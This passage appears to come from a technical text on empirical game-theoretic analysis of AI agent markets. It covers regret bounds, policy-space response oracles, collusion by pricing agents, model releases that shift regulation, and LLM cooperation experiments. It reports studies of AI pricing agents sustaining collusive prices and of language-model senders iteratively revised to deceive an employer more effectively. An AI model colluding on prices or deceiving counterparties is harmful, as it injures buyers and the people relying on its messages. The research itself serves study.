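In the negotiation game, 20% of the time the coordinator tells both owners to use Fair. The other 80% of the time, it tells one to use Tough and the other to use Soft, with each owner equally likely to be assigned Tough. Each owner earns 4 on average. An owner who always used Tough while the other followed the coordinator would earn 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.8, a change of −1.2. Always using Fair would also earn 2.8, and always using Soft would earn 2.6. The ratings are therefore −1.2 for Tough, −1.2 for Fair and −1.4 for Soft.

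Adding a second copy of Soft leaves all of these ratings unchanged, because owners gain no new deviation and the coordinator gains only another way to assign the same behaviour. The ratings are always unique, even when several ways of drawing profiles produce them. Standard software can calculate them quickly from a finished table.

The ratings often contain ties. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on 18 kinds of task, four models from 2024 shared first place, each with different strengths. They consider this sensible when no model is best at everything, but an owner who has to pick one agent might find it less helpful. The ratings also don't predict what a market will do, since they rely on a coordinator that most markets don't have.

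Both rules guarantee protection only against exact copies, and near-copies are far more common among AI agents. When Liu and colleagues added small random errors to the payoffs of the copied prompts, the rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 copies, but this has not been proven to always happen. Sampling error also gives identical agents slightly different payoffs if the analyst runs them separately. For affinity entropy, the analyst has to decide how much two agents' payoffs can differ before they no longer count as copies, and this threshold should be larger than the sampling error.

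Ignoring copies would be a mistake if their number reflects how widely a strategy is used in the market. If a hundred owners use Soft and one uses Fair, a newcomer will mostly meet Soft. That information belongs in the population's starting shares, where it affects which equilibrium the market moves towards, and not in the number of rows in the table.

### Pricing agents that may collude

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, by Yuhong Luo, Daniel Schoepflin and Xintong Wang, shows how much the choice of equilibrium can matter in practice. It examines whether two sellers who repeatedly set prices for similar products, and who choose their pricing software rationally, would end up with software that keeps prices high. The researchers measure collusion from 0%, where average profits are competitive, to 100%, where they match what the sellers would earn by acting as a monopoly.

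A strategy in the study has two parts, a trained pricing policy and a rule for updating it during play. In the main experiments, the policies come from Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price and revises the estimates after every round. The learning rate determines how large each revision is. The researchers trained 500 pairs of agents and sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they held up against an opponent trying to exploit them:

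- Less colluding policies mostly compete, and they resist exploitation fairly well.
- Colluding policies work well with their training partner but are easy to exploit.
- Robustly colluding policies do well on both tests.

Combining these groups with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 gives nine strategies, and an untrained agent is the tenth. To fill the payoff table, the researchers drew a policy for each strategy 40 times. For each draw, they ran every pairing from 100 starting points, so each cell is an average over 4,000 runs. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers update their prices every 15 minutes.

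With equal costs, the payoff table has a pure equilibrium in which both sellers use a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5. Collusion reaches about 70% there and around 50% at the maximum-entropy equilibrium. These figures are running averages over 100 rounds, from a separate set of 2,000 runs for each pairing. The payoff table gives lower figures, about 50% and a little over a third, probably because it also counts the early rounds, when the agents were still adjusting to each other. With either set of figures, the choice of equilibrium substantially changes how worried a regulator should be.

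The text lists three strategies in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but the table lists four. The three in the text are colluding with a learning rate of 0.5, and robustly colluding with rates of 0.05 and 0.005. Their shares in the table are 49%, 28% and 13%. The fourth strategy, robustly colluding with a rate of 0.5, has the other 10%. The table is probably right, since the four shares add up to 100% and all four strategies have a regret of zero.

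The pure equilibrium is also less certain than it appears from the main results, which include only one. An appendix mentions a second, in which both sellers use a robustly colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5. When the researchers tried learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, policies classed as colluding dropped out of the equilibrium. The new mix consisted of policies classed as robustly colluding and produced about 40% collusion. A seller who kept a colluding policy would have had little regret, at most about 3% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Collusion therefore persisted, but its level and the strategies behind it changed.

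Shorter play also favoured robust policies. When play lasted 3,000 rounds, or about a month, the maximum-entropy equilibrium put 83% of its weight on robustly colluding policies and 17% on less colluding ones. Sellers with less time to adapt gain more from a policy that is hard to exploit from the start.

### Unequal costs and GPT-5-mini

Collusion fell sharply when one seller had lower costs. At the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the low-cost seller used only less colluding policies, while the high-cost seller used a robustly colluding policy 76% of the time and a colluding one the other 24%. The payoff table suggests that some collusion remains, because the sellers' combined profits are about a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists. Calvano and co-authors had earlier found 75.9% collusion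 with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings. Letting each seller choose its own strategy appears to remove much of that collusion.

The experiment with language models was much smaller, with the six strategies and 40 runs per cell mentioned earlier. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with four possible prices and 50 rounds. The strategies differed in the advice in the prompt and in the record of earlier play that the model could see. Two of them produced high prices. One had a record of playing against Tit-for-Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, and a prompt that suggested predicting the other seller's strategy and responding to it. The other had no advice and a record of playing against a robustly colluding Q-learning agent. This table shows the profits of these two and of an agent with neither advice nor a record:

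| Own agent | Against Tit-for-Tat record | Against colluder record | Against no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat record | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Colluder record | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No record | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The competitive profit is 0.22 and the monopoly profit 0.34. Luo and colleagues report the first two agents as two pure equilibria. In the rounded averages, however, each does slightly better against the other than against itself, so the pure equilibria would be the two ways of pairing one with the other. The differences are only 0.02 and 0.01, and the 95% intervals for the two agents' regrets are about ±0.008 and ±0.009, compared with well under ±0.001 in the Q-learning experiment with equal costs. We therefore can't reliably tell from these data which pairings are stable, although prices are high in all of them.

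The table also contains a competitive outcome that is almost as stable. If both sellers use the agent with no record, each earns 0.23. None of the six agents earns more than that against it after rounding, so a seller would gain less than 0.01 by switching alone. An analyst who accepts regrets of that size would have to report competition as a possible outcome alongside collusion.

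## Finding strategies the table has left out

In Luo and colleagues' pricing study, some colluding policies dropped out of the equilibrium when the researchers tried a few more learning rates. This can happen with any payoff table, because an equilibrium of a restricted game is stable only against the strategies the analyst included.

The regret calculated from a table is therefore a lower bound, even if every payoff in it is exact. Let Xᵢ be the strategies that the table includes for player i, and Sᵢ all the strategies that player could use. The best strategy in the smaller set can't earn more than the best one in the larger set:

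max over s in Xᵢ of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ max over s in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ)

Subtracting player i's current payoff from both sides leaves the table's regret on the left and the true regret on the right. More runs of the same strategies won't eliminate the difference between the two.

Adding strategies to the table can even temporarily increase how much a player would gain by switching from the table's equilibrium to a strategy still left out. Wellman and colleagues give an example from Jordan and co-authors with two interchangeable players and four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against 2, 8 against 3 and 4 against itself.

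| Strategies in the table | Equilibrium | Regret in the table | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both use 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | Both use 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Both use 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Both use 4 | 0 | 0 |

The true regret rises with each new strategy until the last one, but the analyst calculates zero every time. The order in which strategies are added matters. Strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1, so an analyst who looked for best responses would have added it first and found the equilibrium immediately.

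### A test that passes and misses the better outcome

The usual check on a candidate equilibrium is to try strategies from outside the table against it. Suppose the table for the negotiation game contains only Tough and Soft. Its symmetric equilibrium is the 60–40 mix, in which both strategies earn 2.4. Fair would earn 2.2 against this mix, so no agent would gain by switching to it, and the mix passes the check.

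The test gives the right answer, since the mix is also an equilibrium of the full game. But if the analyst discards Fair because it did not beat the mix, the map will not show Fair–Fair, where each owner earns 4.

Testing Fair against other mixes of Tough and Soft doesn't help, because Fair is never the best response to any mix of the two. If a share t of opponents are Tough and the rest are Soft, Tough earns 6 − 6t, Fair earns 4 − 3t and Soft earns 3 − t. Fair does at least as well as Tough only if t is 2/3 or more, and at least as well as Soft only if t is 1/2 or less, and no t meets both conditions. Fair is, however, the best response to itself.

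A simple precaution is to run each candidate against itself as well, which here takes one extra profile. Fair earns 4 against Fair, and the analyst already knows from testing Fair that Tough and Soft earn only 2 and 3 against it, so Fair–Fair is an equilibrium of the enlarged table. This check still misses outcomes in which the two sides need different new strategies. Searching for those with 50 candidates on each side would mean running 2,500 pairs.

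### Solve, search, add, repeat

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2017, is a general version of the earlier loop of solving the table and searching for a better strategy. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle is any method that returns a good reply to a given set of opponents. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player and estimate their payoff table.
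2. Solve the table. The resulting mix of opponents is the target.
3. For each player, search for a strategy that earns as much as possible against the target. The search can go beyond the strategies in the table.
4. Compare the new strategy's payoff with what the player earns now. The difference is a new estimate of the player's regret.
5. If the gain is large enough to matter, add the strategy, run the profiles it creates, and return to step 2.

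If the target is always a Nash equilibrium, this procedure is the double oracle method, which McMahan and co-authors published in 2003. The search can end when every player's true best response is already in the table, because the current profile is then an equilibrium of the full game.

The search can find different equilibria depending on the starting strategy. In the negotiation game, a search that starts with Fair ends immediately, because Fair is the best response to itself. A search that starts with Tough adds Soft and then ends, and one that starts with Soft adds Tough and then ends. Neither adds Fair, even with exact payoffs and a perfect oracle. An analyst should therefore repeat the search from several quite different agents and keep all the equilibria it finds.

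The target can be something other than an equilibrium. Using an equal mix of all the strategies found so far makes the procedure resemble fictitious play, and using only the latest strategy turns it into self-play. Lanctot and co-authors argued that replies to an equilibrium can become too specialised, and proposed a target that gives every earlier strategy at least a small probability. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which target is best for a given game. In one simple auction, even adding random strategies sped up the search. Wellman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wang and Wellman, who steered the search towards equilibria with desired qualities by training replies to maximise something other than their own payoff.

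With language-model agents, the oracle is rarely perfect. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies the procedure to problem-solving rules written by language models, describes the oracle's job as returning a high-performing strategy, not a provably optimal one. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that exact regret can be computed only in small games. In larger games, the analyst has only the best reply the search found, so the estimated regret is still a lower bound. This bound is tighter than the table's, but how close it comes to the true regret depends on the search.

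### Searching for a better prompt

The easiest way to add a strategy is to write a new prompt for an existing model. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that trade fruit by message. Its oracle generates new instructions, tries them against the current equilibrium and keeps the one with the highest payoff. The table started with four options for an agent's tone: calm, assertive, submissive and any. The search then added angry, relaxed and enthusiastic, in that order. Gemp and colleagues point out that a finite number of steps can never cover everything an agent could say, and that running the language models is expensive.

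Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, search for prompts for both sides of a conversation. In one of their games, a professor writes recommendation letters and an employer decides whom to hire. The professor wants every student hired, while the employer wants only the strong ones, who make up a third of the class. The search ends when it finds no new prompt for either side. This is only limited evidence of an equilibrium, because the search may have missed prompts that would do better.

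When the two sides meet repeatedly, Li and colleagues search for a function that writes a new prompt from the history. A professor's agent can then be honest at first and deceive the employer later, which a fixed tone would not allow. Li and colleagues also found that their models, which developers had trained to behave well, were poor at hiding information. They had another model judge how well each message obscured the truth, and the sender's model used this feedback to revise the message several times. Without such a step, an analyst could underestimate what an owner would gain from a model that deceives more readily.

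Randomly changing the wording is an inefficient way to search for new strategies. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) reports that random sampling often gets stuck on poor guidelines. Its method first analyses the opponent's strategy, then writes guidelines that attack the opponent's weaknesses, fill gaps or introduce new perspectives, and keeps the one that scores best.

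Running the candidates takes most of the compute. Testing 50 prompts in 100 negotiations each takes 5,000 negotiations to add one row. The best prompt's score is probably inflated by luck (the winner's curse), so the analyst should run it again before adding it. The analyst should also check that it isn't a near-copy of one already in the table.

### Training a model or writing a program

Training can change behaviour that prompts can't, but it costs more and requires access to the model's weights. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trains small open models to play four games. It first trains them on about 32,000 example episodes, roughly 8,000 per game, produced by hand-picked expert strategies, and then against opponents. An owner who rents a closed model usually can't do this, so a trained reply is most relevant when the players are developers.

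A reply can also be a computer program. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write one that would beat the current mix of opponents, and repeated this for 20 rounds. They compared three versions of the oracle. The simplest used the model's first attempt, the second allowed up to ten revisions if the program was losing, and the third used AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites many programs in parallel and favours those that score well.

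They tested the results in 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. This table shows each method's average loss to the opponent that beat it most heavily, out of three test opponents:

| How the method finds a reply | Worst average loss |
|---|---|
| Program, first attempt | 19.6 |
| Program, with revisions | 9.8 |
| Program, with AlphaEvolve | 4.4 |
| Trained neural network | 58.4 |

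All four methods followed the same basic procedure, so a weak oracle can leave an analyst with an easily exploited equilibrium. These figures are lower bounds, since a fourth opponent might have done more damage.

Information about the opponents mattered too. In matches of 1,000 rounds of Rock–Paper–Scissors against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, the version with no description of its opponents lost by 614 points in its worst match-up, compared with 67 for a first attempt that had a description.

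A program takes little compute to run once it is written. A language model that chooses every move needs 1,000 calls to play one of these matches. The version with revisions needs at most 220 calls to write all 20 programs, not counting any summaries of the opponents, and the programs can then play any number of matches. These games had only a few possible moves, though. A program can decide when to lower a price, but an agent that negotiates in ordinary language would still need a model to write its messages. *COvolve* (2026) extends the idea to the simulator by having language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them.

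### When to stop searching

A single failed search for a better reply is weak evidence that none exists. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many attempts it takes to find a strategy's weakness. The researchers froze a strategy and had a language model rewrite the opponent's strategy over ten rounds, with four matches per round. For most of the methods tested, the frozen strategy's payoff was lowest in rounds two to four. Later rewrites often did less damage because they were too closely fitted to earlier matches. An analyst should therefore allow several rounds and keep the best reply found, which may not be the last.

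The test also revealed a difference between two methods that had scored almost the same against a fixed field. The first had each agent reply to a summary of its opponents' past strategies, and the second asked a model to reason about what its opponents were thinking. Across 13 games against the other methods in the study, the first averaged 0.533 and the second 0.527. At their lowest point under attack, they averaged 0.421 and 0.369. Each low point is the lowest of ten small samples, which tends to be an underestimate, so both methods probably do somewhat better under attack than these scores.

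To estimate regret, however, the search should maximise the attacker's own gain rather than the damage to the opponent. An owner who switches from Fair to Tough against a Fair opponent cuts the opponent's payoff from 4 to 1, but their own payoff also falls, from 4 to 2, so they have no reason to switch.

The analyst can stop searching when several searches from different starting points, preferably with different kinds of reply, find no gain larger than the smallest difference that matters. The analyst should then confirm the result in new runs, with a margin of error small enough to detect such a gain, and state what the search covered, such as 200 prompts for one model. The kind of reply matters because, among Smithline and colleagues' hand-written and trained bargaining opponents, one rigid rule exposed weaknesses in several language models.

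### What happens when a new model arrives

New strategies also appear when developers release new models. Shapira and colleagues used 80,100 simulated games between 13 models to study how each release changes a market. Their games come in three families:

- In bargaining, two agents divide a sum that shrinks with delay.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price.
- In persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to get a buyer to purchase it.

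Alice and Bob each choose a model, and a regulator chooses the rules of the market. The rules determine what each side knows about the other, what kind of messages they can send, and how long the game lasts or how far ahead the buyer looks. Bargaining has 8 possible sets of rules, negotiation has 12 and persuasion has 8. The regulator chooses the set whose equilibria are fairest or most efficient on average.

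To simulate new model releases, the researchers took every group of 2 to 12 models and added each missing model in turn. That gives 53,079 additions for each game family and each of the regulator's two objectives. After each addition, they recalculated the equilibria and the regulator's choice.

One bargaining example starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama models available. The regulator wants the fairest division, measured by a score on which 1 is a perfectly even split. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both sides can use.

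| Stage | Do the sides know each other's cost of delay? | Alice uses | Bob uses | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | No | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | No | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under the new rules | Yes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

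Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall. The regulator prevents this by making both sides' costs of delay public. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice ends up 0.03 better off than before the release and Bob 0.04 worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. Bob's loss comes from the release rather than the change of rules, because he would earn only 0.40 if the regulator kept the old rules.

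If the rules had stayed fixed, adding a model that nobody wanted to switch to would have left the original equilibrium in place. The omitted model matters because Alice would have used it under the old rules. A deviation test on the four-model table would have found it, since switching to it raises her payoff by 0.02 while Bob keeps the same model. An analyst who looked only at the models the market finally used would have no reason to include it.

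### How often it happens, and what bans do

In many cases, adding a new model helped one side and hurt the other. The Poisoned Apple rate is the share of these cases in which the regulator also changed the rules and neither side used the new model. It reached roughly three in ten in the worst combination of game and objective. The old rules were no longer the regulator's best choice after 43% to 53% of all additions. At least one side had usually adopted the new model when fairness or efficiency improved, but the model often went unused when fairness or efficiency got worse.

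The researchers then allowed the regulator to ban models as well as change the rules. Permission to ban just one raised the Poisoned Apple rate in every combination, including these three:

| Game and objective | No bans | Up to one ban |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

The regulator may score better by banning a different model and changing the rules than by banning the new model. With seven models and up to four bans, a bargaining regulator also has 792 combinations of rules and bans instead of 8, so the best combinations before and after a release can differ widely, as can their payoffs. With a large enough ban budget, the rate usually falls again because the regulator can remove most of the models that would cause trouble. In persuasion with efficiency as the goal, the effect persisted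 even when the regulator could ban nearly every model.

The power to ban never leaves the regulator worse off by its own measure, since it can always ban nothing. The higher rates mean that unused models more often shift money between Alice and Bob. They don't show that markets with bans are less fair or less efficient.

### Are the rates reliable?

Each payoff is estimated from few games. The 28 sets of rules and 169 ordered pairs of models make 4,732 cells. If the data fill all of them, the average is about 17 games per cell overall and fewer than 10 in persuasion. With so few games, the Hoeffding formula can guarantee every arrow in one market only if the smallest payoff gap is about as large as the whole payoff range.

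Actual payoffs probably vary much less than that formula allows for, but the effects are small too. If single-game payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two cells with 17 games each has a standard error of about 0.034, which is larger than the 0.02 that Alice gains by adopting the new model. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 200 games per cell.

Each cell also averages over different stakes, costs of delay and valuations. The dataset has 1,320 configurations, or about 47 for each set of rules, so 17 games can't cover them all. Two models could appear to differ because one happened to play in more favourable configurations.

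**The published intervals leave out this uncertainty.** They are narrow, mostly within 2 percentage points, because the calculation counts each addition as a separate observation. But the 53,079 additions reuse the same 13 models and the same payoffs. Any two models appear together in a quarter of the groups, so one bad estimate can affect thousands of results. Resampling the games and recalculating every payoff table, equilibrium and choice of rules would give a better interval.

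Noise could also create some of the effect. Even if all 13 models were equally good, sampling error would make some look better than others, and adding one could change the regulator's choice. Running the analysis on simulated data from equally good models would show how high the rate can get by chance.

Averaging over equilibria raises a separate problem: a release can change the average even if the market stays at the same equilibrium. With only Tough and Soft, the negotiation game has three equilibria, and each owner's average payoff across them is 3.47. Adding Fair keeps all three and creates four more, including Fair–Fair, but the average falls to 3.34. A market already at one of the old equilibria could stay there, leaving its owners' payoffs unchanged. The method does avoid selecting an equilibrium to support a particular conclusion, and it counts a model as unused only if it has zero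 probability in every equilibrium the solver returns. Reporting how often the effect holds at each equilibrium separately would show how much the result depends on averaging.

The case that this mechanism exists is therefore stronger than the case for any particular estimate of how often it occurs. One real example is enough to show that an unused model can change the rules and the payoffs, and a few hundred more games in the relevant cells could confirm the example above.

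Shapira and colleagues don't claim to have found the effect in a deployed market. They acknowledge that their model leaves out markets with many agents, competition between platforms, learning over time and regulators with incomplete information. It also doesn't explain why a developer would release a model, so they assume Alice's release rather than predict it.

The 13 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, are also a restricted set of strategies. Nobody searched for the best reply to them, and owners can build much more than a bare model. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) describes five agents built for the same three families of games. They combine a language model with set strategies, a check that each move is legal and a fallback if it isn't. They played 298,357 games in 15 days. Including them in the study would add 155 ordered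 pairs for each set of rules, or 4,340 cells in all.

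## Checking the map against deployed agents

An analyst can read a finished map as a normative account of what owners would do if they chose well, or as a descriptive account of what owners and their agents do now or will do next. On the normative reading, no owner at Fair–Fair should switch alone, given these payoffs.

Suppose every owner in the negotiation game uses Tough. Each earns 0 and could earn 2 by switching alone to Soft. The descriptive reading fails, because this market isn't at any of the game's equilibria. The normative reading still holds, and is useful here because it shows owners what they lose by staying with Tough. To refute it, someone would have to either find an error in the payoffs, for example by moving one owner to Soft and seeing them still earn 0, or find an agent outside the table that makes leaving a predicted equilibrium worthwhile.

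*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* addresses the normative question of whether prices can stay high when sellers choose their software rationally. A survey showing that most sellers use other software wouldn't answer it.

Most of the evidence on fit concerns the moves that agents make inside a game, such as cooperating or defecting, and not the owners' choice of agent. If an agent cooperates where theory predicts defection, its payoffs in the empirical game already reflect that habit. This behaviour contradicts only an analysis that assumed textbook equilibrium play instead of running the agents. The habit still matters if it depends on wording, stakes or the model's version, because simulated payoffs may then not carry over to real deals.

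### Cooperation where theory predicts competition

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and earn less per unit as total output rises. In the two-agent version, agent i produces xᵢ and earns 15xᵢ − xᵢ(x₁ + x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1, but either could then get about 31.6 by raising its output to 5.625, so that profile has a regret of about 3.5.

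Each agent began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its output to 2.5. Cooperation faded as the game neared its end, and in the last round the agent played its best response.

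This depended heavily on the prompt. Agents that Yao and colleagues told to maximise profit in the current round converged on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise profit over all rounds changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. The prompt that the researchers print for cooperative play comes from their other game, in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and it gives much more guidance. It explains that everyone would benefit if all agents bid lower, and advises the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. The experiments are good evidence that a prompt can produce cooperation, but weaker evidence that agents would cooperate without such advice.

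Cooperation also failed under two conditions that are common in markets. With more than two agents, play became erratic when each agent saw only the total of everyone's actions, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. When one agent valued output much more than the other, both essentially played best responses.

Yao and colleagues describe each agent as putting a weight on other agents' profits, which rises from 0 to 1 as trust builds. They calculate the weight from each move by solving one equation for one unknown, so they could find a weight to fit almost any move. They derived their rules for how the weight changes between rounds from the same experiments. A proper test would be to predict moves in games that the rules had not been fitted to.

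Some agents may cooperate because they expect the other side to choose as they do. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models seemed to treat copies of themselves specially, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs.

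In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability q expects −2q − 5(1 − q) = −5 + 3q from cooperating and −4q from defecting. Cooperating therefore looks better to it when q exceeds 5/7, about 71%. An arrow in the response graph holds the opponent's choice fixed, so an agent that reasons from correlation may not follow it.

Testing an agent only against copies of itself can overstate how well it will do with other agents. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios and scored how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Scores were 6 points lower on average when different models were paired than when a model was paired with a copy of itself, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

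Model families also differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, recorded 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. Coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that gap may exist because the two models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, but the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial per cell. Cuhel and colleagues found that families can respond in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so an analyst can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

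### Wording, language and stakes

Cobben and colleagues presented their scenarios as stories, such as one about two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised Nash play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that maximise total payoff by 10.6 points. With the payoffs alone and no story, models chose the Nash action in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games. In a pure coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered the score by 10.5 points. These shifts are probably not noise, because the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across five repeats of the original test.

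A simulator that gives agents a payoff table may thus make them more competitive than they would be in an ordinary conversation about a lease. More runs wouldn't reveal the error, since every run would use the same wording.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) collected 72,000 decisions from four models in five languages. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. Results varied with the language and with whether the prompt called the agent cooperative or selfish. Telling agents how many rounds they would play generally improved cooperation. Theory predicts the opposite, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

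Some of the language effect may come from a flaw in the prompts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reused the same prompt files in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* and noticed that the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. They treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations of one.

Their own experiment multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes no arrow and no equilibrium. The models' behaviour changed anyway:

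| Model, playing itself | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. This pattern reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen or Grok. Han and colleagues point out that theory predicts the same behaviour at every scale only for an agent that weighs nothing but the stated penalties and ignores how the numbers look. Payoffs measured on $10 deals may therefore not hold for $1,000 deals, so an analyst's runs should use the stakes, currency and language of the market they are meant to describe.

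### One river, several simulations

The choice of simulation method can change the result as much as the choice of model. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia for 100 years. Each household decides every year how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households get the water first, and downstream ones can also fish in the lake at the river's end if enough water reaches it.

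The researchers kept the water supply and costs the same and changed how households made decisions. In one version households followed fixed rules, in another a language model decided for each farmer, and in the game-theoretic versions neighbouring farmers played a game over water. The patterns were "strikingly different". Under the fixed rules, downstream households lived off fishing for some periods, but in the game-theoretic versions without a tax on water use they often had no activity. The language-model version was closer to the fixed-rule version in its mix of farming and fishing, but closer to the game-theoretic versions in how wealth was distributed.

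One of the differences clearly arose because the farmers had no explicit option to plant nothing. When a language model defined the game, it gave farmers a choice between "high" and "low" irrigation, and the models playing the farmers never took "low" to mean planting no fields. Downstream households kept planting at a loss and went deep into debt. When an expert replaced this with a choice of 0 to 10 fields, their debts stayed close to zero. A missing strategy can produce a false equilibrium in the same way that this missing action produced the debts.

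In a further version, the researchers added the tax to the expert's game, and every household then farmed and fished throughout. The tax changes the payoffs, so this result shouldn't count as a disagreement between methods. Shi and colleagues didn't compare any version with what farmers in the basin actually did, so the study can't show which method was most accurate. The payoffs in the game-theoretic versions came from a language model in one case and an expert's formula in the other, whereas the empirical games described earlier estimate theirs from repeated runs.

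### Models that change or disappear

A map can be correct when an analyst draws it and wrong a few months later. Affonso compared successive generations of small models that had all played in the same tournament:

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

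An owner who upgraded within either company's model line would have got an agent that played the Prisoner's Dilemma very differently. The two companies' models changed in opposite directions, so no general correction for model age would have helped.

Retiring models also prevents other researchers from checking old results. An earlier study by Fish and colleagues found that language models setting prices kept them high. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports that its researchers could not replicate this because the models were no longer available. They used a similar prompt on newer models, which charged the competitive price from most starting points. Without the old models, they couldn't tell whether the change of model or something else in the set-up explained the difference. Cobben and colleagues lost access to two of their 15 models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before they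 could repeat their runs.

To date a map, the analyst should record the first and last day of the runs, not just the year, along with the exact version of each model, the full prompts, tools and settings, and the stakes and language of the deals. Buscemi and colleagues ran their tests between 10 and 15 February 2025 and give a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is enough to identify it. For Mistral's model they give the name "mistral-large-latest", which can refer to a different model after an update. Their list of models includes GPT-4, but their results discuss GPT-4o.

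When a developer updates one agent, only the profiles that include it need new runs. How much work that saves depends on the number of players:

| Game | Profiles with the updated agent | All profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Two interchangeable players, 13 agents | 13 | 91 |
| Buyer and seller, 13 agents each | 25 | 169 |
| Ten interchangeable players, 5 agents | 715 | 1,001 |

The analyst should start with the market's current profile and the single switches away from it. In the earlier example of 100 agents that all use A, those are five profiles. All five need rerunning if A changes, but only the one containing B does if B changes. These reruns show whether the current profile is still an equilibrium, though a new version of B could also create an equilibrium elsewhere. The old version should keep its own row while any owner still uses it.

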